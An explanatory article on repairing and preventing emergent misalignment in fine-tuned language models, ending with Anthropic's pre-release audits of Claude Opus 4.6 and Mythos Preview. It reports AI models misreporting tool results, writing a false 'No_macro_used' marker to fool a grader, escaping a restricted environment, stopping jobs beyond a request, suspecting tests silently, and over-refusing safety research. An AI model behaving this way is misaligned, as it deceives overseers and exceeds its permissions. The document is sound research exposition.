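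A comparison that controls for length gives better evidence that the content of the examples matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) misaligned the same Qwen model with bad medical advice, then repaired copies of it with equal amounts of different kinds of text. Correct medical answers reduced misalignment by 12.5 percentage points more than general chat data did. Correct answers to the original questions worked no better than correct answers to other medical questions. A developer who knows which subject went wrong may therefore be able to repair the model without finding every bad example.

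Finding the bad examples is still useful if the developer can repeat the fine-tuning. Epifano measured a misalignment rate of 28.5% with the original data, 26.8% after deleting a quarter of the bad answers, and 19.5% after replacing that same quarter with correct answers. After deletion, the other bad answers still shape the model, whereas each correction also adds an example of good behaviour. Developers can also change the fine-tuning method so that it does not strengthen the trait.

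### Whether the feature gave an earlier warning

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared on their 44 test prompts when 25% of the health advice was wrong or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model had a misalignment score of 0% on the same prompts but was more deceptive in other tests.

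By then the researchers knew which of the 2.1 million features to watch because they had studied models with the failure. A developer facing an unknown problem wouldn't know this. To see how much this knowledge mattered, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An auditor could read 100 feature descriptions and become suspicious, but would still need some idea of the failure to test which features mattered.

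An alarm based on this feature would also miss some problems. After brief fine-tuning on human-written data, GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers along with many incoherent ones, but the toxic persona was not very active. Wang and colleagues think a different process was responsible. They also caution that their audit was easy because the fine-tuning was short and the bad behaviour was obvious. Longer training might change the model so much that features learned from the base model no longer describe it well.

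Later work suggests that models scoring 0% may still have been misaligned on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt told the model to put its answers in a Python string, which resembles the code in its training. Under this prompt, even models trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers.

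That is the same share at which the toxic persona feature had begun to rise. The match could be a coincidence, because the two studies mixed the insecure code with different harmless data. But the feature may have been detecting a real fault that the usual questions could not reveal.

Tests of a repaired model can also miss remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, far more than the 120 or so that seemed to be enough for OpenAI. Misalignment on the usual questions was close to zero, but with the coding prompt it was 0.41%, compared with 0% for a model that had never seen the insecure code. Even this low rate matters in a widely used model, because it answers so many coding questions. A developer who repairs a model with good examples should retest it on prompts that resemble the bad training data, and check whether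 the toxic persona and assistant features have returned to their original levels.

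## Changing fine-tuning to prevent a diagnosed trait

Training on good examples can repair a model after bad fine-tuning, but it may leave part of the fault in place. A developer who already knows the direction behind a trait can act earlier by changing the fine-tuning itself. In mid-2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, proposed doing this with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up).

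OpenAI found its toxic persona feature by searching through models that had already gone wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute a persona vector from only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and writes questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both prompts. Another language model scores the answers, and the pipeline keeps the pairs of answers in which only the prompt asking for the trait produced it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers.

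This procedure fails when a prompt cannot bring the trait out. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pipeline with five pairs of prompts and 50 questions. For three of their nine test cases, including hate speech that the model refused to write, no pairs of answers passed the filter, so they kept the pairs with the largest difference in scores.

### Screening the training data

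The projection of an activation onto a persona vector measures how strongly the trait is present. Chen and colleagues used this to monitor models, because the projection at the end of a prompt helps predict whether the reply will show the trait. They also used it to screen training data before any training took place. For each question *i* in a dataset, they compared the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given:

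$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^{\text{data}} - h_i^{\text{own}}\right) \cdot \hat{v}$$

Each *h* is the average activation over one answer, and *v̂* is the persona vector scaled to length one. Suppose an answer in the data scores 7 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 2. The difference of 5 suggests that training on this example would make the model more sycophantic. If a question about a flatterer in a novel makes both answers score 6, the difference is 0, so the topic alone does not count against the example.

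Chen and colleagues tried this on a large collection of real conversations. Fine-tuning on high-scoring examples produced more of the trait, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly displayed it. For instance, requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy.

A developer could delete the flagged examples, but the evidence for deletion is mixed. Epifano found that correcting bad medical answers worked better than deleting them, and he cites a study in which deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents generally failed. Another study he cites used pairs of better and worse answers. Swapping the labels on the most suspect pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting the pairs did, but only at the largest of the three amounts tested.

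Deletion also works better for some traits than others. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting answers for 5% of its training prompts. For broad traits, removing the tokens that carried the trait was less reliable than steering during training or changing the prompts. This makes sense for a trait such as overconfidence, which can affect the tone of every sentence in an answer.

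### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering changes the model's activations during fine-tuning but leaves the training data unchanged. The developer adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait to the residual stream during fine-tuning, then removes it when training ends. A simple example shows why adding an "evil" vector during training can make the resulting model less evil.

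Suppose that an invented model's activations have a component *w* along the evil direction, currently 1, and that the training data would fit best if this component were 5. With steering of strength *s*, the error and the resulting push on *w* are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + s - 5)^2, \qquad -\frac{dL}{dw} = 5 - w - s$$

Without steering, the push is 4, so training raises *w* to 5 and the model becomes more evil. With *s* = 4, the total is already 5, so the push is zero and training leaves *w* at 1. After the developer removes the vector, the model is no more evil than it was before training. With *s* = 6, the total is 7, so the push is −2 and training lowers *w* to −1, below where it started.

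*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this push in real models. Without a defence, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers pushed its activations further along the evil vector. Adding that vector reversed the push, and the same happened for five other traits in Qwen and for evil in three other models. The defence depends on which vector the developer adds. A random vector of the same size did not reverse the push, and the model still learned 98% as much of the trait as it did with no defence. With a sycophancy vector, it learned 95% as much.

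Steering could also lower a trait the model already had, as in the last case of the invented example. Grant and colleagues took a model they had made strongly evil and trained it on more of the same data. On a scale of 0 to 100 for evil, it scored 61 points lower with steering than without.

The push along the vector only partly explains why steering works. When the researchers removed that part of the training signal, steering became less effective but still gave some protection. The size of the reversal also did not predict how well steering worked across traits and models.

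### What preventative steering costs

An alternative to preventative steering, which adds the persona vector during training, is to fine-tune as usual and subtract the vector whenever the model runs. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared the two methods by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning these true but unfamiliar facts also made the model hallucinate more, perhaps because both involve stating things it previously had no basis for. Either method could bring hallucination back to its original level. Fine-tuning without steering raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Accuracy dropped to 37% when the vector was subtracted after training, but only to 79% when it was added during training. Steering after training also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while preventative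 steering largely preserved them.

In later studies, steering during fine-tuning did not always prevent the trait as completely. Grant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on moderately evil answers raised Qwen's evil score to 34.3 without steering but only 1.3 with it. With more extreme answers, the score was 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that openly displayed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength they tried, sycophancy was still 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, and hallucination was at least 70% in every model. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. That may explain part of the difference between their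 results, but the training data also differed.

Stronger steering suppresses more of the trait but can also block learning that the developer wants. Grant and colleagues tested this by rewriting the evil answers in capital letters. Selective steering would let the model learn to write in capitals without becoming evil. At the strength they used for most tests, steering reduced the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Higher strengths prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

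Safety can also change while the MMLU score stays steady. Tang and colleagues found that MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points as they varied the steering strength. But steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have prevented much of that damage. Steering against sycophancy raised the success rate in Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so this small increase could be noise. The larger changes are a good reason to retest refusal after any such intervention.

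### Removing a concept throughout training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in July 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model normally and measures how its activations changed. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the few directions that account for most of the change. The developer can also use features from a sparse autoencoder. A person or a language model then reads the text that most activates each direction and selects the directions that represent the unwanted concept.

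The developer then starts again from the original model and fine-tunes it with those directions removed at several layers:

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of *Q* are the selected directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. This is the ablation described in the first section, extended to several directions. If *Q* contains only the direction (1, 0), activations of (6, 3) and (60, 3) both become (0, 3). Strengthening the first number therefore cannot improve the model's fit to the data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen it. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

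*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. It points out that someone has to interpret the features again for each new model, and that nobody had shown whether the method works across a wider range of models. It instead proposes stopping fine-tuning earlier, which requires no access to the model's internals.

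CAFT did less well than preventative steering in a comparison by Riché and colleagues. Each of their nine datasets taught a wanted trait together with an unwanted one. For example, one was meant to teach the model to answer in French, but its examples also gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, though the uncertainty was large. The researchers had also changed CAFT to find its directions in a model trained only on the unwanted trait, which should have made the concept easier to isolate. CAFT still depends on someone recognising the concept, so if no direction at a layer seems to match it, the method leaves that layer unchanged.

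### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind preventative steering without using the model's internals. The developer includes an instruction in each training prompt to show the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already elicits the behaviour, training is less likely to make it the model's default.

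In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model only on solutions that passed the one test shown but did not solve the problem. Each training prompt included an instruction to write code that would work only on that test. The resulting model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning.

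Prompts that brought out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation. But small changes in wording could matter. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared this with preventative steering and two simpler methods. One penalises the model for departing from its original predictions. The other mixes in 5% safe examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to general questions after fine-tuning on each kind of bad data.

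| Defence | Insecure code | Bad legal advice | Bad medical advice | Bad security advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% |
| Penalty for departing from the original | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Selected safe examples | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Preventative steering reduced misalignment by an average of 97%, and the selected examples reduced it by 94%. Inoculation prompting worked better on a 32-billion-parameter version of the model. Preventative steering did not interfere with learning harmless behaviors, such as answering questions in Faroese, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning (RL). Ordinary RL raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With an evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% or, at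 a higher strength, fell to 38%. Steering probably spoiled the attempts the model was learning from. With inoculation prompting, accuracy again reached 91%.

That difference matters for production training, which relies heavily on RL. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training. Riché and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company. It is less effective against the hacking itself, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes that protection as only partial in RL. The tests of preventative steering and CAFT described here all used open models.

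Inoculation can also leave the trait in the model, where a prompt can bring it back. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who proposed the method at about the same time as Wichers and colleagues, trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was malicious and evil. The model behaved well by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily made it misaligned.

Harmless prompts can also trigger a trait that the training was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, which made it identify as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the formatting from its training data. They then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%, and even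 an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the behavior. In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, and only the exact training instruction brought misalignment back. Production RL also trains a model on its own output, so it may leave fewer such triggers.

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid triggers by replacing the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of added weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it during fine-tuning with its weights fixed, then removed it. In three tests where inoculation prompting created hidden triggers, the basic version of the adapter created none that they could find. It also worked on hate speech, which the model would not produce when a prompt asked for it. However, models kept less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering.

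### Whether the trait returns by another route

Bad training data rewards the model for producing bad answers. If a developer blocks one direction, that reward remains, and the model may learn another way to produce the same answers. Blocking a few directions might still be enough, because Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the activity of only 7% to 27% of features, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change.

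In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 20 features at layer 20 that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty that applied whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. After one pass through a set of bad financial advice, the misalignment rate was 40% without the penalty and 2.8% with a strong one, but 12% of answers with the strong penalty were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a similar reduction with almost no extra incoherence. Penalizing the same features also worked on other kinds of bad data, and a lower penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six datasets.

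Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more passes, even with strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers to test whether changes there were getting around the block, but misalignment still returned. They then took a model in which it had returned and, as the model generated each token, replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's. This removed the misalignment, so its cause had to be present by that layer. They searched that layer again and found more features that could control misalignment. When they repeated the training with both the old and new features blocked, misalignment stayed lower, which is strong evidence that it had returned through other directions at the same layer.

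The meaning of the blocked features may also change during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. But good reconstruction does not establish that each feature kept its meaning. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) repeatedly removed features linked to deception and retrained the model. Blocking the original features after retraining badly damaged the model's ability to predict text, and the paper concludes that even brief retraining had made the old feature dictionary invalid. It also found that deception could move back onto features the researchers had already removed.

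A single direction may not account for the whole trait, even before training has had time to work around a block on it. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), ablating a model's own misalignment direction after fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the misalignment rate from about 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. The misalignment direction therefore mattered, but about half of the misalignment did not depend on it at the layers tested.

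Preventative steering should be less exposed to this problem, because it supplies the trait during training and so reduces the pressure on the model to learn it another way. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the evil score under preventative steering levelled off early and stayed level through three passes of training, whereas under inoculation prompting it rose gradually. But on the most extreme data, the score under preventative steering levelled off at about 33 out of 100, so the model was still learning part of the trait. Most of this remaining effect disappeared when the researchers tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. A retest under new conditions could therefore make the defence look more complete than it was.

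These studies disagree on which defence is best, and each favoured the method its researchers had proposed, on datasets they had chosen. *BLOCK-EM* found its penalty better than preventative steering and inoculation prompting, Riché and colleagues favoured their adapters, and Kaczér and colleagues preferred their selected safe examples. A developer would need to compare the methods on the actual fine-tuning data, for as many passes as the final training run will use. If the trait returns partway through, the developer has to repeat the diagnosis on that version of the model, because the directions that mattered at the start may no longer be producing it.

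## Audits of two Claude models before release

To use defences such as preventative steering, a developer must first know which trait to prevent. But investigators auditing a model before release often start with a strange transcript and only a vague idea of what caused it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) suit these audits because they translate activations into text, so investigators don't have to choose a concept to search for first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how NLAs work and how Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

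### Turning an activation into text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The researchers insert the activation into this prompt in place of one token's list of numbers, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs. It keeps the copy's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a final learned step converts its output into a reconstructed activation. Training tries to bring the reconstruction close to the original:

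$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the activation scaled to length one, *V*(*h*) is the description, *R* is the reconstructor and *h̄* is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if *R* always outputs *h̄*.

Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) on a passage about cooking and (0, 1) on a passage about law. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 0.5 on each passage. If the verbaliser describes the first activation as "a recipe for onion soup" and the reconstructor turns that into (0.9, 0.3), the squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. If the error on the law passage is also 0.1, the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

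An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because its earlier training never included activations in place of words. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

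RL then trained the verbaliser on new activations, reinforcing the descriptions that the reconstructor could convert back most accurately. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions by supervised training. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a description can be invented

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. If the cooking passage were a recipe for bread, "a recipe for onion soup" would be false but would still score 0.8, because the reconstructor needs only the word "recipe". Real NLAs make similar errors. When Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, its NLA named a chronicle that did not appear in the text.

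*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study of the method, found that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for details. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than these, which anyone can compare with the text. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer things the activation does not contain.

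The same study trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary descriptions and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. They ended with nearly the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Even in the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during RL. One likely reason is that both kinds of description usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The Opus 4.6 NLA was much more accurate than either of the first two despite a lower FVE, so reconstruction scores are a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true.

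The researchers at Anthropic also tested whether the verbaliser's descriptions might contain a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### How investigators check a description

Anthropic's auditors look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were more often true in tests. They then look for support from another method, such as an attribution graph, a changed prompt or a search of the training data.

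The reconstructor also provides a way to intervene. Researchers edit the description *z*, reconstruct both versions, and steer along the difference:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA indicated that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and steered the model accordingly. About half the time, it switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". However, the edit could have made "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned.

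A second test avoids this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering the model based on this change made odd answers much more common. Neither word names a number, so the description had apparently captured how the model represented the situation. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

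### Answering English questions in Russian

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's abilities and safety, describes several problems that auditors investigated by examining the model's internals. Their tool, called an "activation oracle" in the card, appears to be an early version of the NLA's verbaliser.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. A distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The one at "sitting" referred to "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active before "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

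The same pattern appeared in transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model used it, and rarely to other foreign languages. The model seemed to infer the user's native language from very weak evidence.

This suggested a fault in the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would learn to look for signs of a hidden native language and reply in it. The researchers searched for such examples and found them. They did not report training a model without these examples to see whether the switching stopped, so the evidence for this cause is that the data closely match the behaviour.

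### Working out 24 and writing 48

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the right answer to a problem but kept writing a different one, a behavior Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In one geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated an area of 24 cm² and then wrote 48. Its reasoning became increasingly agitated, and it blamed a demon at one point before giving 48 as its final answer.

An attribution graph traced that answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A description from the same part of the text included "the standard answer is 48". The model apparently already had the number memorised when it began to calculate.

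The cause, according to the training records, was a wrong answer key, which had led RL to reward the model more for 48 than for 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with this kind of error. This suggests correcting the answer key. Training the model to reason more carefully would not help much, because its reasoning was already correct and the reward would still favour the wrong number.

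The auditors also found features for panic and frustration in some of these episodes. But the panic feature was also active in many long chains of thought that showed no distress, so it is not enough on its own to identify thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports a similar pattern in that model. Across 40 examples, signals for negative emotions such as outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer. In one example, the wrong answer was a variable name in code instead of a number.

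### Misreporting a tool's result

Opus 4.6 also sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. In one test, the auditors asked it to run a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user the result was 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

Researchers first found features related to deception inside the model, which raised the possibility that it had intended to mislead the user. But an attribution graph suggested that Opus 4.6 had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and that when it reported the tool's output, an "ends in 91" feature from that earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool.

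The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. At that point a description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model therefore seems to have recognised the false report after making it, without having planned it.

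An auditor who relied only on the deception features could have misdiagnosed the failure. Training against an intention to deceive might do little about two answers competing for the model's attention. It would be better to train on examples where a tool contradicts the model's own calculation and the correct response is to report both results. However, the evidence comes from a detailed analysis of one example, and Anthropic does not identify any training data that caused the behaviour.

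### Suspecting a test without saying so

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model can try to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but the NLA descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". As with Mythos 5.2, this suspicion makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

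To measure this unstated evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check whether the description of each one referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. They sampled tokens because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover long transcripts in full.

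If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, this rule would count about 5% of transcripts as aware. Among transcripts of 50 real coding sessions by Anthropic staff, the researchers found two that counted as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% as a rough estimate of the background rate.

The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The rate in ordinary conversations on Claude's website was below 1%.

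Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate did not rise on any of them, though several differences were too small to be meaningful. These results support using the measure for comparisons, but the absolute figures are less reliable. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, so it must have missed some cases.

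Outside tests of the model's behaviour, run by UK AISI and quoted by Anthropic, are consistent with this. UK AISI reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

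The auditors then suppressed several directions related to evaluation awareness and repeated the behavioural tests. The most effective direction came from contrasting a prompt about an AI "undergoing testing" with a prompt about an AI having an ordinary conversation. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests from users or system prompts. Its rate of misaligned behaviour was then higher than Claude Opus 4.5's normal rate but lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing random directions had much less effect.

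In tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed close to zero. This is reassuring, but steering did not remove all of the model's suspicion that it was being tested. On the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness remained fairly common. The increase in cooperation with misuse could mean that the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. It could also mean that asking "is this a test?" helps the model recognise harmful requests, in which case suppressing the direction damaged a useful safeguard.

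Some of the suspicion may come from training. Features for evaluation awareness were active in about one in a thousand RL transcripts, and the auditors looked at which tasks activated them. One task, meant to train against sycophancy, started the model partway through a long and increasingly emotional conversation. Others were broken, such as using an empty database or proving a false theorem. In most of these cases the model stated its suspicion openly, so these tasks are only possible sources of the suspicion it left unstated.

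### Concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) calls the model the company's most capable to date. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, says Anthropic at first withheld it from the public because it could have given attackers a huge number of unknown software flaws.

In one training task, Mythos Preview had to edit something without using macros (small automated scripts). It used a macro anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. Its written reasoning did not explain the line. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes NLA descriptions of the line as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

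The false line alone is evidence of an attempt to mislead, and the descriptions suggest that the target was the program or model grading the task. If the grader accepted the line, training would strengthen the trick, so developers would need a grader that checks the code for a macro. The closest causal test is the one with odd and even numbers, but it used Opus 4.6 and a much simpler setting.

More serious incidents involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a version that escaped a restricted environment and then posted its method on public websites. In another incident, a user asked the model to stop one evaluation job and it stopped others as well. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of outside notes on the system card, reports that features for concealment,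 strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even when the model's written reasoning did not make clear what it was aware of.

According to the notes, the model was aware its actions were deceptive. The features are good evidence that it represented the actions as deceptive, but weaker evidence that a plan to deceive caused them, because Opus 4.6's deception features became active only after it had misreported the tool's result. To establish that such a plan existed, investigators would want to find the features active before the act and show that suppressing them prevents it.

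### Calmer models, more destructive actions

The auditors did intervene when studying destructive actions, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. They steered Mythos Preview with emotion vectors (directions associated with particular emotions) and persona vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism. *Section 4b*, also from the outside notes, reports that steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions by about 4%. Steering towards negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia, or towards caution and perfectionism, reduced them by about 5% to 6%.

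The proposed explanation is that positive emotion vectors make the model deliberate less before acting, and the others make it deliberate more. In transcripts without steering, the signal for positive emotions rose from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations above the comparison level over the five actions before a destructive one, which fits this explanation. The steering results show that these vectors can affect how often the model acts destructively, though the changes were small. The results do not establish that the vectors account for most destructive actions, or that the model feels anything.

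Given this result, training a model to be calmer to prevent signs of distress, such as the outbursts in answer thrashing, might also make it less careful. Training it to stop and check before an irreversible action would target the suspected problem more directly.

### What changed before release

In its accounts of these four problems in Opus 4.6, Anthropic does not mention changing the data or training in response before release. The investigations traced the language switching to faulty fine-tuning data and the thrashing to wrong answer keys, so both had an obvious fix. Anthropic saw the language switching in earlier versions and did not see distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use. According to the outside notes, thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, but the notes do not attribute the drop to corrected answer keys.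 The released Opus 4.6 still sometimes falsified tool results. In response to unstated evaluation awareness, Anthropic changed its auditing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks in future audits.

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to fix earlier models' tendency to refuse legitimate AI safety research. Refusals fell from around 60% in the Claude 4.5 models to 14% in Opus 4.6. Complaints from outside testers, including UK AISI, prompted this work, while the analysis of the model's internals examined a refusal that remained. It found that features for harmful and deceptive requests became active while Opus 4.6 was still reading the researcher's message. The model was apparently mistaking the research for misuse, so training it on more examples of legitimate requests that look suspicious might help.

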